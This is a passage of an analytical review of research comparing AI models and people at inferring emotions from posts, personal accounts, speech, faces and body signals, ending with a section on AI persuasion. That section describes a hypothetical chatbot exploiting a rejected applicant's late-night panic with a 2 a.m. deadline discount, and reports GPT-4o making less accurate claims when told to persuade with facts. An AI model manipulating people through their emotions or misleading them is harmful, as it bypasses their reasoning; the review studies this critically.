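Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison using everyday writing. In their study, 123 Americans each uploaded five to 15 of their own posts from the past year and marked every emotion each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, sex and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the posts from the same screenshots as the strangers, with much the same instructions.

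| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models' lead over similar annotators came entirely from recall. At these rates, if the writers marked 100 emotions in total, the models would find 50 and wrongly add about 82, while the similar annotators would find 29 and wrongly add about 47.

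In the example, the models make over 70% more guesses than the annotators with no loss of precision. People who guess more usually become less precise, because they add labels they are less sure about. This suggests that the models' higher recall comes from extracting more information from the posts, rather than just from guessing more.

Some of the gap may come from the way Li and colleagues combined the labels. They counted an emotion only if at least two of the three similar annotators marked it. If each annotator independently has a 39% chance of noticing an emotion, at least two of the three will notice it only 34% of the time. Voting hurts models less because they agree with each other more. Scored individually, similar annotators had an average recall of 0.39, but their precision was only 0.32 and their F1 was 0.30. Those averages aren't calculated in quite the same way as the ones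 in the table, but they suggest that voting doesn't explain the whole lead.

Annotators with backgrounds similar to the author's did as well as the models or better at recognising grief, sadness and curiosity, and both people and models had trouble with relief. Sharing the author's background helped people only slightly. Telling the models the author's age, sex and race made almost no practical difference to their scores.

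Many of the worst failures were on posts with too little information. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley, and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. A reader might guess the love, but nothing in the post suggests optimism. Other posts were replies from Reddit discussions that the readers couldn't see. Some writers chose "neutral" for posts that contained obviously emotional language.

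Authors labeled the emotion their post expressed, so someone who felt miserable while writing a cheerful birthday message could correctly label it joyful. Asking about expressed emotion probably made the task easier than guessing what authors felt, since an expressed emotion should be detectable in the post. It may also have helped the models in particular, because they can identify what people usually mean by such messages. The study shows that models beat strangers at identifying what authors thought they had expressed, but it is weaker evidence that models are better at identifying what authors felt.

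### Events from people's own lives

In *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions with Appraisal Theories*, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) asked 2,379 people to describe times they had felt particular emotions by completing sentences such as "I felt anger when...". The participants wrote 6,600 short accounts and rated each event on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden it was and how much control they had. For 1,200 of the accounts, the researchers replaced the emotion word with dots and asked five strangers to work out what the writer had felt.

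*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers correctly identified the writer's emotion from 13 options about 50% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The ten small open models tested in the paper were right about 40% of the time or more. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was right about 55% of the time. GPT-4's lead over the readers is small, and the two percentages come from separate analyses.

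*Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives an example of readers misjudging a writer's emotion. One person wrote about organizing a funeral service for an aunt. Most readers thought the writer was sad, but the writer had felt proud. The readers pictured someone with no control over a death, while the writer was thinking about having organized the service well. A model that has learned what people usually feel about funerals would probably make the same mistake.

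A score of 50% also understates how well the readers did. Someone who passes an exam may feel joy, pride and relief together, but only the emotion the researchers asked about counts as correct, so even a reader who knew everything the writer felt would sometimes choose the wrong one. Troiano and colleagues noticed that people kept choosing the same events for these three emotions, and eventually gave writers the same list of topics to avoid for all three, including births, promotions and passing tests.

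The appraisal ratings avoid this problem because the writers rated every event on all 21 scales. Ruder and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict those ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 1.45 points, compared with 1.57 for an individual reader. GPT-4 was closer than an individual reader to the writers' ratings on all 21 appraisals.

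But an error of 1.45 is large on a five-point scale. If the writers had used all five ratings equally often, someone who answered 3 every time without reading anything would have an error of 1.41. The writers probably used the extremes more often than that, which would make the error from always answering 3 larger. Still, neither the readers nor GPT-4 inferred an individual writer's view of an event very accurately.

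Pooled ratings from readers were more accurate than GPT-4's. When Ruder's group took the most common of five people's ratings, the error fell from 1.57 to 0.99. Doing the same with five GPT-4 ratings reduced the error from 1.61 to 1.12. People plausibly gained more from pooling because they make different mistakes, while repeated answers from one model are mostly alike. This supports the critics' view that a model's advantage over one person comes partly from giving a less erratic answer.

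It is uncertain how far the groups were ahead, because GPT-4 improved more than voting should allow. In an earlier check, its repeated ratings of the same event typically differed by only about 0.6 points. Removing random differences of that size should reduce an error of 1.61 to about 1.55, but the pooled error was 1.12. The pooled figures may come from a different calculation, in which case they can be compared with each other but not with the errors for single answers.

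People and GPT-4 both predicted writers' emotions more accurately from longer accounts, with the improvement levelling off at around 400 to 500 characters. About two-thirds of the accounts were no longer than 100 characters, or roughly one sentence. Much of the error in this dataset therefore comes from how little the writers said, and a more capable model couldn't recover what they left out.

### Strangers and friends

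Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, ran a test closer to the usual one for empathic accuracy, using videos of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. Some of the 127 students watched the videos and others read transcripts, while GPT-4, Claude and Gemini had only the transcripts. The models inferred the speakers' emotions at least as accurately as the students, and this held for positive and negative emotions separately.

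The models did this without seeing the speakers' faces or hearing their voices, as some of the students could. That fits the earlier finding that people who only hear a speaker do about as well as people who can also see her. Oded and colleagues think the words may contain more information about feelings than people manage to use.

Matching the students doesn't necessarily mean being very accurate, because the comparison shows only who did better. In a preprint also titled *Reading Between the Lines*, the researchers wrote that words alone can support "high empathic accuracy". The more modest wording in the published abstract, "accuracy in emotional appraisal", is therefore better.

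On CAREBench, which also uses people's accounts of their own lives, the stronger of the newer models tested matched or beat human observers on some tasks too. Given this and the results from posts and remembered events, the models' lead is unlikely to depend on one unusual dataset.

However, Li's annotators, Troiano's readers and Oded's students were all strangers to the people they judged. Friends and dating partners have done better than strangers in experiments without AI, but researchers don't yet seem to have compared them with a model judging the same people. Sharing an author's age, sex and race wouldn't tell a reader what a friend might know, such as which college Amy wanted or that she makes jokes when she is upset.

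A fair comparison would separate skill at reading emotions from knowledge of the writer. Researchers could ask a friend, a stranger and a model to judge the writer's emotions from the same message, then give the stranger and the model some of the friend's earlier conversations with the writer. If the model then matched the friend's accuracy, the friend's advantage would lie mostly in knowing facts about the writer. If it didn't, friends may also know how to interpret things the writer hasn't put into words. This matters for chatbots that people talk to every day, because a chatbot with months of saved conversations has more information about the writer than a stranger reading one post.

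### Feelings at the moment of speaking

Models are less accurate when people report how they feel right now. El-Tawil and colleagues trained several models on part of a large collection of podcast clips that listeners had labelled for valence and activation. They then tested whether these models, and two language models without this training, could predict speakers' own ratings.

In one set of 273 monologues, each about two minutes long, the speakers rated their own emotions straight after talking. One model's predictions of activation, based on the sound of their voices, matched outside observers' ratings fairly well, with a concordance of 0.48, but their concordance with the speakers' own ratings was only 0.03. The best of the other models reached 0.13 on the speakers' own ratings, which is still very low. Valence was easier to predict, with most models scoring between about 0.26 and 0.34.

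Human observers also scored low. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged observers' ratings over each monologue, the concordance with the speakers' own ratings was 0.35 for valence (how good or bad the speaker felt) and −0.18 for activation (how calm or excited she felt). The best models were therefore about as good as the observers at judging valence, and neither could judge activation.

The models did much better on activation in a second set of recordings, with a concordance of up to 0.53. Those speakers had rated themselves afterwards, while watching the recordings. A person who has just finished speaking can take into account her pounding heart, or a worry that she didn't mention. When she watches herself later, she sees the same face and hears the same voice as an observer, and may decide that she was calmer than she had thought because she looks calm.

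Either kind of rating can be the better one. A rating made straight away is closer to the experience, but a person in a hurry may sum up two minutes of mixed feelings badly. Re-watching the recording gives them time to go through it piece by piece, but they have to reconstruct the feeling from what they remember and how they looked. The second set also used actors, who were presumably trying to make their emotions visible, and who rated clips averaging about four seconds. Nobody can tell from these recordings how much of the difference in results came from re-watching.

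Predictions of valence were much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, scored each passage from 1 to 5 for personal significance. When the same model predicted the valence of the monologues, its concordance with the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 for monologues with the highest significance score, 0.49 for those with the next highest, and close to zero for those with the lowest scores. With the actors, concordance reached 0.7 at the highest score.

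El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that people show their feelings more openly when a subject matters to them. That is plausible, but a wider range of feelings may also explain some of the improvement. People probably feel very good or very bad about important events and fairly neutral about trivial ones, and large differences are easier to detect. Suppose a model's guesses are typically off by one point. If the speakers' true feelings typically vary by half a point, the guesses will correlate with them at 0.45. If the feelings vary by two points, the correlation will be 0.89, even though the model's errors are the same size.

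The researchers checked whether significance went with more positive or more negative feelings, and found almost no relationship. But that check wouldn't show whether significant passages were more extreme in both directions. The result is still useful, because a model that can identify when a subject matters to someone can also estimate, to some extent, when its predictions are reliable. It doesn't show that the model can detect small changes in mood.

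Models can also predict activation to some extent from short speech samples. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) had 934 young Americans record short descriptions of their situation, thoughts and feelings on their phones, and rate their emotions at the same time. Using a total of 12,285 recordings, the researchers trained models on the self-reports of some participants and tested them on others. The predictions correlated with people's own ratings at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for activation and 0.24 for sadness.

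These models probably did better on activation partly because they learned from self-reports instead of listeners' impressions. If a tired person talks in a lively voice, a model trained on listeners' labels may learn to classify her as excited, while a model trained on her own ratings can learn that words such as "tired" go with low activation. Koch and colleagues found that words about fatigue were among the best predictors of activation, while traditional measures of the voice, such as pitch and loudness, added little. The recordings and the scoring also differed from El-Tawil's, so the training may not fully explain the better result.

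A correlation of 0.37 is modest. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a model this accurate could pick the more contented of two people about 63% of the time. For sadness, the figure would be about 58%, while random guessing would get 50%. The study shows how much information models can find in a short recording, but it doesn't show whether they find more than people do, because Koch's group didn't ask human listeners to make the same predictions.

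### When self-reports are wrong

Supporters of AI could object that these tests penalize models when people misreport their emotions. If Amy is disappointed but reports that she is fine, a model that correctly detects her disappointment is marked wrong. Li and colleagues did find labels that looked careless, but kept them because nobody could check what the writers had really felt. Troiano and colleagues, who paid participants per account, acknowledged that some might have invented events, for instance after running out of real ones. One person wrote 33 accounts.

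Careless mistakes in self-reports lower the scores of both AI and human judges, but they can't easily create a false lead. Suppose that, in a test with two possible answers, a model is right about people's true feelings 70% of the time and a stranger is right 60% of the time. If 15% of the self-reports are wrong at random, the model will score 64% and the stranger 57%, so the model's lead will shrink from ten points to seven.

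Random errors in people's reports also can't explain most of the low scores. Suppose that two reports of the same feeling, made moments apart, would correlate at 0.6. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of the feeling would then correlate with a single report at about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. Adjusting for this would raise the models' correlation for contentment from 0.37 to about 0.48, which would still leave most of the variation in contentment between people unexplained.

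Systematic mistakes in self-reports are more troubling because they can favour the model. People often report the feeling that seems appropriate, such as gratitude for a present they dislike. A model that has learned this convention will predict "grateful" and be marked right, while a friend who notices the disappointment will be marked wrong. Self-report then has some of the same weakness as consensus scoring, since it rewards the conventional answer. Oded's students and Li's annotators could have lost some points this way, though we can't tell how many from either study.

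Asking people more than once and averaging their reports reduces random error. With the same assumed correlation of 0.6, averaging three reports would raise the highest possible score from 0.77 to about 0.90. The reports would have to be close together, because feelings change, but not so close that people repeat their last answer. Averaging won't correct an error that people make every time, such as saying they are fine when they aren't.

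*Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales* (Bång, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of evidence about people's feelings: a standard questionnaire on which they rated 20 feelings, and five short phrases in which they described how they felt. The paper also reviews earlier work in which computer scores based on people's written answers correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 with questionnaires about depression, satisfaction with life and harmony in life. Those correlations are close to the highest that the questionnaires' own reliability allows.

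For depression and anxiety, the written answers tended to predict sick leave and visits to the doctor better than the questionnaires did. Bång and colleagues also randomly assigned people to experience a church, a shopping mall or a park, and found that people's written descriptions captured changes in mood that the questionnaire missed. So when a model disagrees with someone's rating, the rating may be the less accurate of the two. But the model in these studies was reading answers to a direct question about people's feelings, which is much easier than inferring those feelings from a post about something else.

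Written descriptions and ratings are both self-reports, so someone who wants to hide a feeling can leave it out of both. Later behaviour, such as taking sick leave, is more independent, but it can have other causes, such as the flu. Several measures may be most useful for identifying cases where they all agree. If models still predict emotions better than people do in those cases, errors in a single self-report are unlikely to be the reason. Researchers would have to report the remaining cases separately, because feelings that show up clearly on every measure are probably the easiest to predict.

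### How a model can lead with a low score

Current evidence suggests that models often beat people at this task while both do poorly. A post, a sentence about a funeral or a short recording contains only some of the information needed to work out what its author felt. Models seem to use that information better and more consistently than an individual stranger does, but neither has the rest, which may include what happened that morning, what the person had hoped for and what she decided not to mention.

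Models have predicted better than individual strangers even when the correct answers came from the people concerned, which contradicts the critics' strongest claim, that models only appear better because raters set the answers. But the lead is small where researchers have measured it, at 0.08 in F1 on the posts and 0.12 points in the appraisal ratings. Pooling several strangers' guesses may be enough to reverse it. "Superhuman" therefore overstates the evidence, which shows that models are better than one stranger at a task neither does accurately.

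Errors like these matter more when judging one person than when judging the average mood of a large group. If a school wants to know whether a particular student is in distress, it would be little help that the software makes slightly fewer mistakes than a stranger, especially if a teacher who knows the student is available.

Most of the models in these comparisons are now old, and newer ones may do better. The largest gains will probably come from giving models more information, such as longer accounts, earlier conversations and answers to questions they ask. People would benefit from this information too, so a fair test of a newer model would have to give it to both the model and the people.

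## Tests in which the true answer is known independently

An experimenter who causes a state herself doesn't have to rely on self-reports, which can be wrong. If she puts a student's arm in ice water, she knows it hurts, whatever he says and whatever raters see in his face. If she tells him to lie about a friend, she knows he is lying, provided he follows her instructions.

These tests are less realistic, though. The best of them concern pain and lying, neither of which is quite an emotion. Pain is partly a bodily sensation, and a liar may feel guilty, amused or nothing. The participants also have little at stake. A student who fakes pain for a camera has probably never tried it before, while someone making a false injury claim may have practised for months, so a program that detects the student's faking could still miss the false claim.

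### Real and faked pain

Marian Bartlett, Gwen Littlewort and two colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in *Current Biology* in 2014. Volunteers held an arm in ice water for a minute, which hurts immediately but does no damage. They also put an arm in warm water and pretended to be in pain. Observers watched silent videos of the volunteers' faces and tried to tell which pain was real.

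The observers were right 51% of the time, according to *Decoding Fake Pain*, a commentary by the Oxford researcher Katja Wiech for the International Association for the Study of Pain. Macmillan Learning reports that the experimenters then gave a new group an hour of training, showing them pairs of videos of the same person and telling them which one was fake. This group was still right only about 54% of the time. The software was right 85% of the time.

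The software first measured 20 facial movements, such as lowering the brows, in every frame of a video. A second program then learned which patterns of movement over time indicated faked pain. UC San Diego's *Computers spot false faces better than people* explains that people use the same muscles for real and faked pain, so no single movement identifies a faker. The difference is in the timing of the movements. For example, fakers opened their mouths too regularly.

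The test used 50 videos. If each counts as a separate trial, the software's true accuracy is plausibly between about 73% and 92%. Even the lower figure is far above the observers' accuracy.

*Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain* (Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee, 2009) reports an earlier experiment by the same group. The researchers filmed 26 students, using water at 3°C for the real pain and 20°C for the faked pain. They trained the software 26 times, each time on 25 students, and tested it on the student they had left out, so it was never tested on anyone it had been trained on. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 170 undergraduates.

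But the software and the undergraduates did different tasks. The undergraduates judged one video at a time, while the software scored 88% at telling which of two expressions was real and which was faked. Judging pairs is easier, because an expression that is hard to read alone may look fake next to a real one. Under the usual statistical assumptions, 88% on pairs is equivalent to about 80% on single videos, which is still a large lead over the undergraduates.

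The researchers' first method scored only 72% on the same scale. Trying several methods on the same 26 students and keeping the best tends to produce an inflated score, because some of the improvement may be luck. The 88% score also represents 23 of 26 students, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 71% to 96%.

The order of the tasks matters too. Littlewort and colleagues reasonably had every student fake the pain before feeling it, since someone who has just taken her arm out of ice water can copy what she remembers. They filmed a second group in the opposite order but left that group for a later paper. The 88% therefore applies to people imagining a pain they haven't just felt. A patient who exaggerates a real back injury is more like the second group.

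No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison. The review *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions* found two studies that tested both people and software on faked pain, both described here. Another review, *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, cites the same two results as evidence that machines outperform people.

Research on pain is less encouraging. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic with manual coding of faces in pain and concluded that a person still needed to check the software's output. In *Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression*, experimenters gave people heat or electric shocks, each at three strengths, or nothing. Two observers with some training then sorted 3,706 samples into these seven categories. They were right 21% of the time,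 compared with 14% for guessing and about 20% for a basic automatic method. The task was close to impossible, because the observers had only the strength of people's reactions to tell heat from electric shocks. The result shows that a face may not contain enough information to identify the true answer, even when researchers know it.

Automatic systems also have to distinguish real pain from other kinds of distress. *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* points out that researchers had trained most of these systems only on examples of pain and no pain. Such a system might mistake a frightened patient for one in pain, which is again a problem of specificity.

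Wiech worries that a program that has learned the typical pattern of pain expression may classify people who express real pain unusually as faking. If 100 out of 1,000 patients were faking and the software classified 85% of each group correctly, it would catch 85 fakers and wrongly flag 135 honest patients, so about 61% of the people it flagged would really be in pain.

### Detecting lies

People are also bad at spotting lies. Across many experiments they have been right about 54% of the time, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that police officers don't do significantly better than anyone else. One reason is that people tend to believe what they hear. That makes sense in daily life, where most statements are true, but it lowers their accuracy in an experiment where half the statements are lies.

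Computers seem to do much better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 models that judged written or transcribed statements, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements are lies.

Researchers often don't know who was lying. Only 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used fully checkable statements, such as a description of an object. More often, researchers told people to lie and trusted them to do it. Others relied on court verdicts or raters' impressions, which raises the dispute about labels again.

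The results that Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, obtained for three collections show how much this could matter:

| Statements | How researchers decided who lied | GPT-4o, reading the words | Network that saw only the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom clips | The verdict | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| Descriptions of people the speaker liked or disliked | The experimenter's instructions | 55.7% | 54.1% |
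| Hotel reviews | Where the review came from | 74.5% | No video |

Lies in real trials may be easier to detect because defendants have more to lose and so show more strain. But a guilty verdict doesn't prove that every denial in the clip was a lie, and a model may partly be learning what persuades juries. The collection also has only 121 clips, and some people appear in more than one. A network could score well by recognising a defendant or a courtroom. When an experimenter decided who would lie, both systems did about as well as people usually do.

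The hotel reviews have a different flaw. Paid workers wrote the fake ones, while the genuine ones came from travel sites, so a program may learn to tell the two groups of writers apart. Loconte and colleagues found that about a quarter of the reports they reviewed used this family of datasets.

Language models also tend to favor one answer. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), people judged 59% to 64% of statements true, while early models judged 67% to 99% true. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found the same tendency in models given simple instructions, and larger models were not notably more accurate than smaller ones.

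In other settings, the bias is instead toward judging people to be lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on people who denied cheating in a game, and the model called more than three-quarters of them liars. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the experiments, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truthful statements.

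The model's accuracy at those rates depends on how many people lie. If half of them do, accuracy is about 53%, close to guessing. If one in ten lies, it falls to 26%, because the model labels most honest people as liars. When Markowitz and Levine used a realistic share of liars, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% on interviews that people judge correctly over 70% of the time.

Instructions can change how often a model calls statements true without improving its accuracy. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge the same 700 statements using each of seven theories of deception. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, ranging from 51% to 59% across theories, but the share of statements that the models called true ranged from 32% to 88%. The models called fewer statements true when given a theory that honest people offer checkable details, and more when given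 a theory that most people are honest. Supplying relevant passages from the research behind the theory, which the researchers did for half of the judgements, made no significant difference to accuracy.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models. The others included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are old, so the average doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Loconte's review is similarly limited because the team searched for studies in March 2025. In that review, large language models did about one point worse than simple statistical methods, possibly because researchers had mostly given them instructions instead of training them to detect lies.

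Systems that detect lies from video do better when researchers train and test them on the same collection of recordings. *DecepGPT* (2026) improved on earlier specialised models by four to five points on each of three collections. *DeceptionX* (2026) used a harder test, training on two collections and testing on a third. Its average accuracy was 57%, about three points better than the best rival. *SVC 2025* (2025) set up a competition in detecting lies from video and sound because systems had done so poorly on unfamiliar collections.

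Programs that judge text have the same problem. Loconte and colleagues estimate that testing on a different dataset lowers accuracy by about five points on average, and cite cases where accuracy fell to chance. For example, a program that had learned to detect lies about opinions failed on lies about intentions. The words that give away an invented hotel stay presumably differ from those that give away a false alibi.

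### Signals from the body

Sensors might pick up signs of emotion that people can't hide, even when their faces and words reveal little. Researchers at Penn State University have made a stretchy sticker that measures skin temperature, sweat, heart rate and blood oxygen. DeGeurin (2025) reports in *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)* that the sticker identified the correct emotional response 89% of the time.

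That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people wore the sticker and whether the software was trained on their readings. People's normal pulse rates differ. If one wearer's pulse is normally 60 and rises to 85 when she is afraid, a program trained on her readings can learn that 85 means fear. It will then mistake a calm person whose pulse is normally 85 for a frightened one. A device that each owner calibrates could still be useful, but its accuracy on people whose readings it was trained on isn't evidence that it can recognize emotions in strangers.

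Samples in this field can be small. The contest on bodily signals mentioned earlier had only 30 volunteers. Hours of recording from each volunteer produce many data points, but the sample is still only 30 people.

A group led by Daniel Strauss at Saarland University measures the faint electrical signal that the muscles around the ear still produce, even though people can no longer prick up their ears. According to idw's *Ohren verraten unsere Gefühle* (2026) ("Ears reveal our feelings"), the signal shows within a fraction of a second how strongly something affects a person emotionally. The group has proposed the term "super-emotional intelligence", and the announcement raises the question of what we should allow a machine to do if it recognises feelings better than any human.

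But activation, or how strongly something moves a person, doesn't tell us which emotion she feels. Amy's ear muscles might respond equally strongly to an acceptance and a rejection, and a fast pulse or sweaty skin could come from fear, anger, excitement or climbing stairs. Strauss says that the ear muscles reveal what people feel as they listen, which is more than a measure of intensity can show. His group showed in 2020 that these muscles respond to new or important sounds, so some of the signal may reflect attention more than emotion.

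Combining several signals could narrow the possibilities. But experimenters usually produce emotions by showing films, and they know which film they showed, not what each viewer felt. If they treat the film as the correct answer, a program that labels everyone watching a horror film "afraid" will score 100%, even if a fifth of the audience was amused rather than afraid.

A program might also learn to recognise the film. If a door slams 12 seconds into the horror film, everyone's ear muscles may jump at that moment, and a program could learn to call any jump at 12 seconds "fear". That program would pass a test on new people who watched the same film. To rule this out, researchers need to test the program on new films as well as new people.

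### What a valid claim of superhuman accuracy requires

The ice-water studies come closest to supporting a claim of superhuman accuracy, because the experimenter knows the true answer without relying on anyone's opinion. The courtroom clips don't meet this condition, and experiments with films meet it only in part, because the experimenter knows which film was shown but not what the viewer felt. Claims should also go no further than what the experimenter knows. In the ice-water studies, she knows whose arm was in ice water, so her results can show that a program detects real pain in students, but not that it detects sadness.

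Researchers should then test the program on new people in new settings. Littlewort's software was tested on students who were not in its training data, but they were in the same laboratory and doing the same task as the students who were. Researchers tested only 24% of the lie-detection models in Loconte's review on an independent dataset.

People and machines should also get the same information, as they did in the 2014 pain study, where both had only the silent videos. A sticker that measures someone's pulse has different information from a person looking at her face. The sticker may well be more useful, but that doesn't show it would do better with the same evidence. Sometimes people have the advantage. For example, an interviewer can ask a suspect an unexpected question, while a program that reads the transcript is limited to the questions somebody else asked.

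The size of the machines' advantage depends heavily on which people they are compared with. Machines that judge text reach 74% accuracy, compared with 54% for unaided people. But people who use structured methods, such as scoring a statement for particular kinds of detail, reach about 70%, which narrows the gap from 20 points to about four. That comparison is uncertain, because researchers have often tested the structured methods on small samples and on the same data they used to develop them.

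In the pain studies, a larger panel of ordinary observers wouldn't have been more accurate. If people are right half the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is also right half the time. Better-trained people might have done better, since Littlewort and colleagues cite research in which observers improved substantially when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Comparing the software with a certified coder of facial movements would be a harder test still, but coding about 13 minutes of the 2009 videos took 60 hours. The coding showed that students lowered their brows more when they were faking. However, the researchers didn't ask the coder to say which videos were fake, so nobody knows whether the software would have been more accurate.

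Finally, researchers should report how uncertain the result is. If expert observers are known to be right 70% of the time, a study would need about 64 independent cases to show that a program with a true accuracy of 85% is better, and about 640 if the program's true accuracy were 75%. These figures assume the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Several readings from one person don't count as independent cases. The pain studies were large enough to show that the software beat observers who were close to guessing, but too small to show a modest lead over experts.

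By these standards, the claim that the pain software is better than untrained or briefly trained observers at catching students who fake pain in a laboratory is reasonably well supported. The research described here on lie detection and bodily signals doesn't support an equally strong claim. Loconte and colleagues suggest that researchers could test their programs more convincingly by publishing the plan in advance, freezing the trained program and then collecting new data. For pain, another laboratory could film patients as well as students, have half of them fake the pain after feeling it, and compare the frozen software with certified coders on the same videos.

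## Whether reading emotions better makes AI more persuasive or manipulative

To influence someone through her emotions, an AI system has to infer her state, choose a message that suits it, and deliver the message before the state passes. The message then has to change what she believes or does. A program that detects when students are faking pain completes only the first step, which doesn't by itself give it any influence over them.

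Suppose the state college rejects Amy, and a few hours later, at one in the morning, she opens a chatbot run by a company that sells admissions coaching. The chatbot could infer that she is panicking, tell her about applicants who gave up too soon, and offer a discount that ends at 2 a.m. The attempt fails if she is only tired, if the story annoys her, or if the offer arrives the next day, after she has talked to a friend. More accurate emotion reading improves the inference about her mood and perhaps the timing of the offer, but it helps little if the company doesn't know what to say to a panicking applicant.

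### When accuracy matters

Mass persuasion often requires only knowing how people typically react. Suppose a charity can send a cheerful appeal or a calming one. The cheerful appeal gets donations from 12% of people in a good mood and 4% of anxious people. For the calming appeal, these rates are reversed. If 70% of the audience is in a good mood and the rest are anxious, the charity can send everyone the cheerful appeal or try to read each person's mood first.

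| How the charity chooses the appeal | Share who donate |
|---|---|
| Cheerful appeal for everyone | 9.6% |
| Software that reads moods correctly 60% of the time | 8.8% |
| Software that is right 70% of the time | 9.6% |
| Software that is right 80% of the time | 10.4% |
| Software that is always right | 12.0% |

The software is useful only if it is right more than 70% of the time, and even perfect software adds only 2.4 points. A charity that knows what works on most people already gets most of the benefit without the software.

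By contrast, a betting company that wants to win back one customer who has quit needs information about him in particular, such as when he is lonely and has just been paid. It can't learn this from the fact that most customers feel fine on a Tuesday, and models given only a post or a short recording haven't been very accurate about individuals.

### The case for concern

People who worry about emotional manipulation by AI can point out that models already predict typical reactions better than most individuals can, which is enough to write a good appeal for a large audience. A chatbot can also change its approach as the person replies. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) cite research in which computers inferred personal characteristics from Facebook likes, posts and card spending. They argue that language models now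 make it cheap to turn such profiles into tailored arguments. A chatbot with months of saved conversations, or access to the user's smartwatch, might also learn when she is easiest to sway.

Only some of this would be manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion is open about its goals and gives people facts and reasons they can examine, while manipulation bypasses their ability to reason or exploits its weak points. The chatbot would be informing Amy if it told her that the college accepts appeals for another two weeks, but the discount that ends at 2 a.m. would be manipulative because it works by giving her no time to think.

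Several large experiments have found that chatbots can change people's minds. It is less clear that they do it by understanding the person they are talking to.

### What personal information adds

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025). In these experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

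The researchers gave some of the models information about the participant, such as how she had rated the statement and why. In more elaborate versions, they also used nine facts about each participant, including age, gender and party, to train the chatbot or to help choose its replies. Across all the versions, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point. Telling a model to argue using facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

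Two of the other instructions depended more on understanding the listener. Moral reframing fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing involves asking about their experiences and listening without judgement. Models given either instruction did worse than models told only to be persuasive. The models may have used the methods badly, but the result isn't evidence that insight into the listener made them persuasive.

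An argument full of factual claims can still be misleading, though. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The experiments also included a method that may use emotional information without instructions to do so. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points for the open models the team had trained itself, but only by about 0.6 for commercial ones. If worried people respond well to a certain kind of reply, such a system could learn to send it to them without labelling anyone as worried. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether this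 happened.

A smaller experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour), seemed to find a much bigger effect of personalization. In short online debates, 900 people argued with either another person or GPT-4 about questions such as whether the United States should keep the penny. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

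Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a person without it. If 30% of people move after debating a human, that increase would raise the share to about 44%. Put another way, the paper reports that when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, the personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

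That comparison both replaces the human with a machine and adds the personal information, so isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but in September 2026 the team published an *Author Correction* explaining that this was a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the personal information, but the plausible range runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit, a small one like Hackenburg's, or none.

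Neither team gave the models data about people's emotions or checked what emotions the models inferred. The weak results for personal facts such as age and political party don't prove that reading moods would be useless, because a person's mood may change several times in an evening while those facts stay the same.
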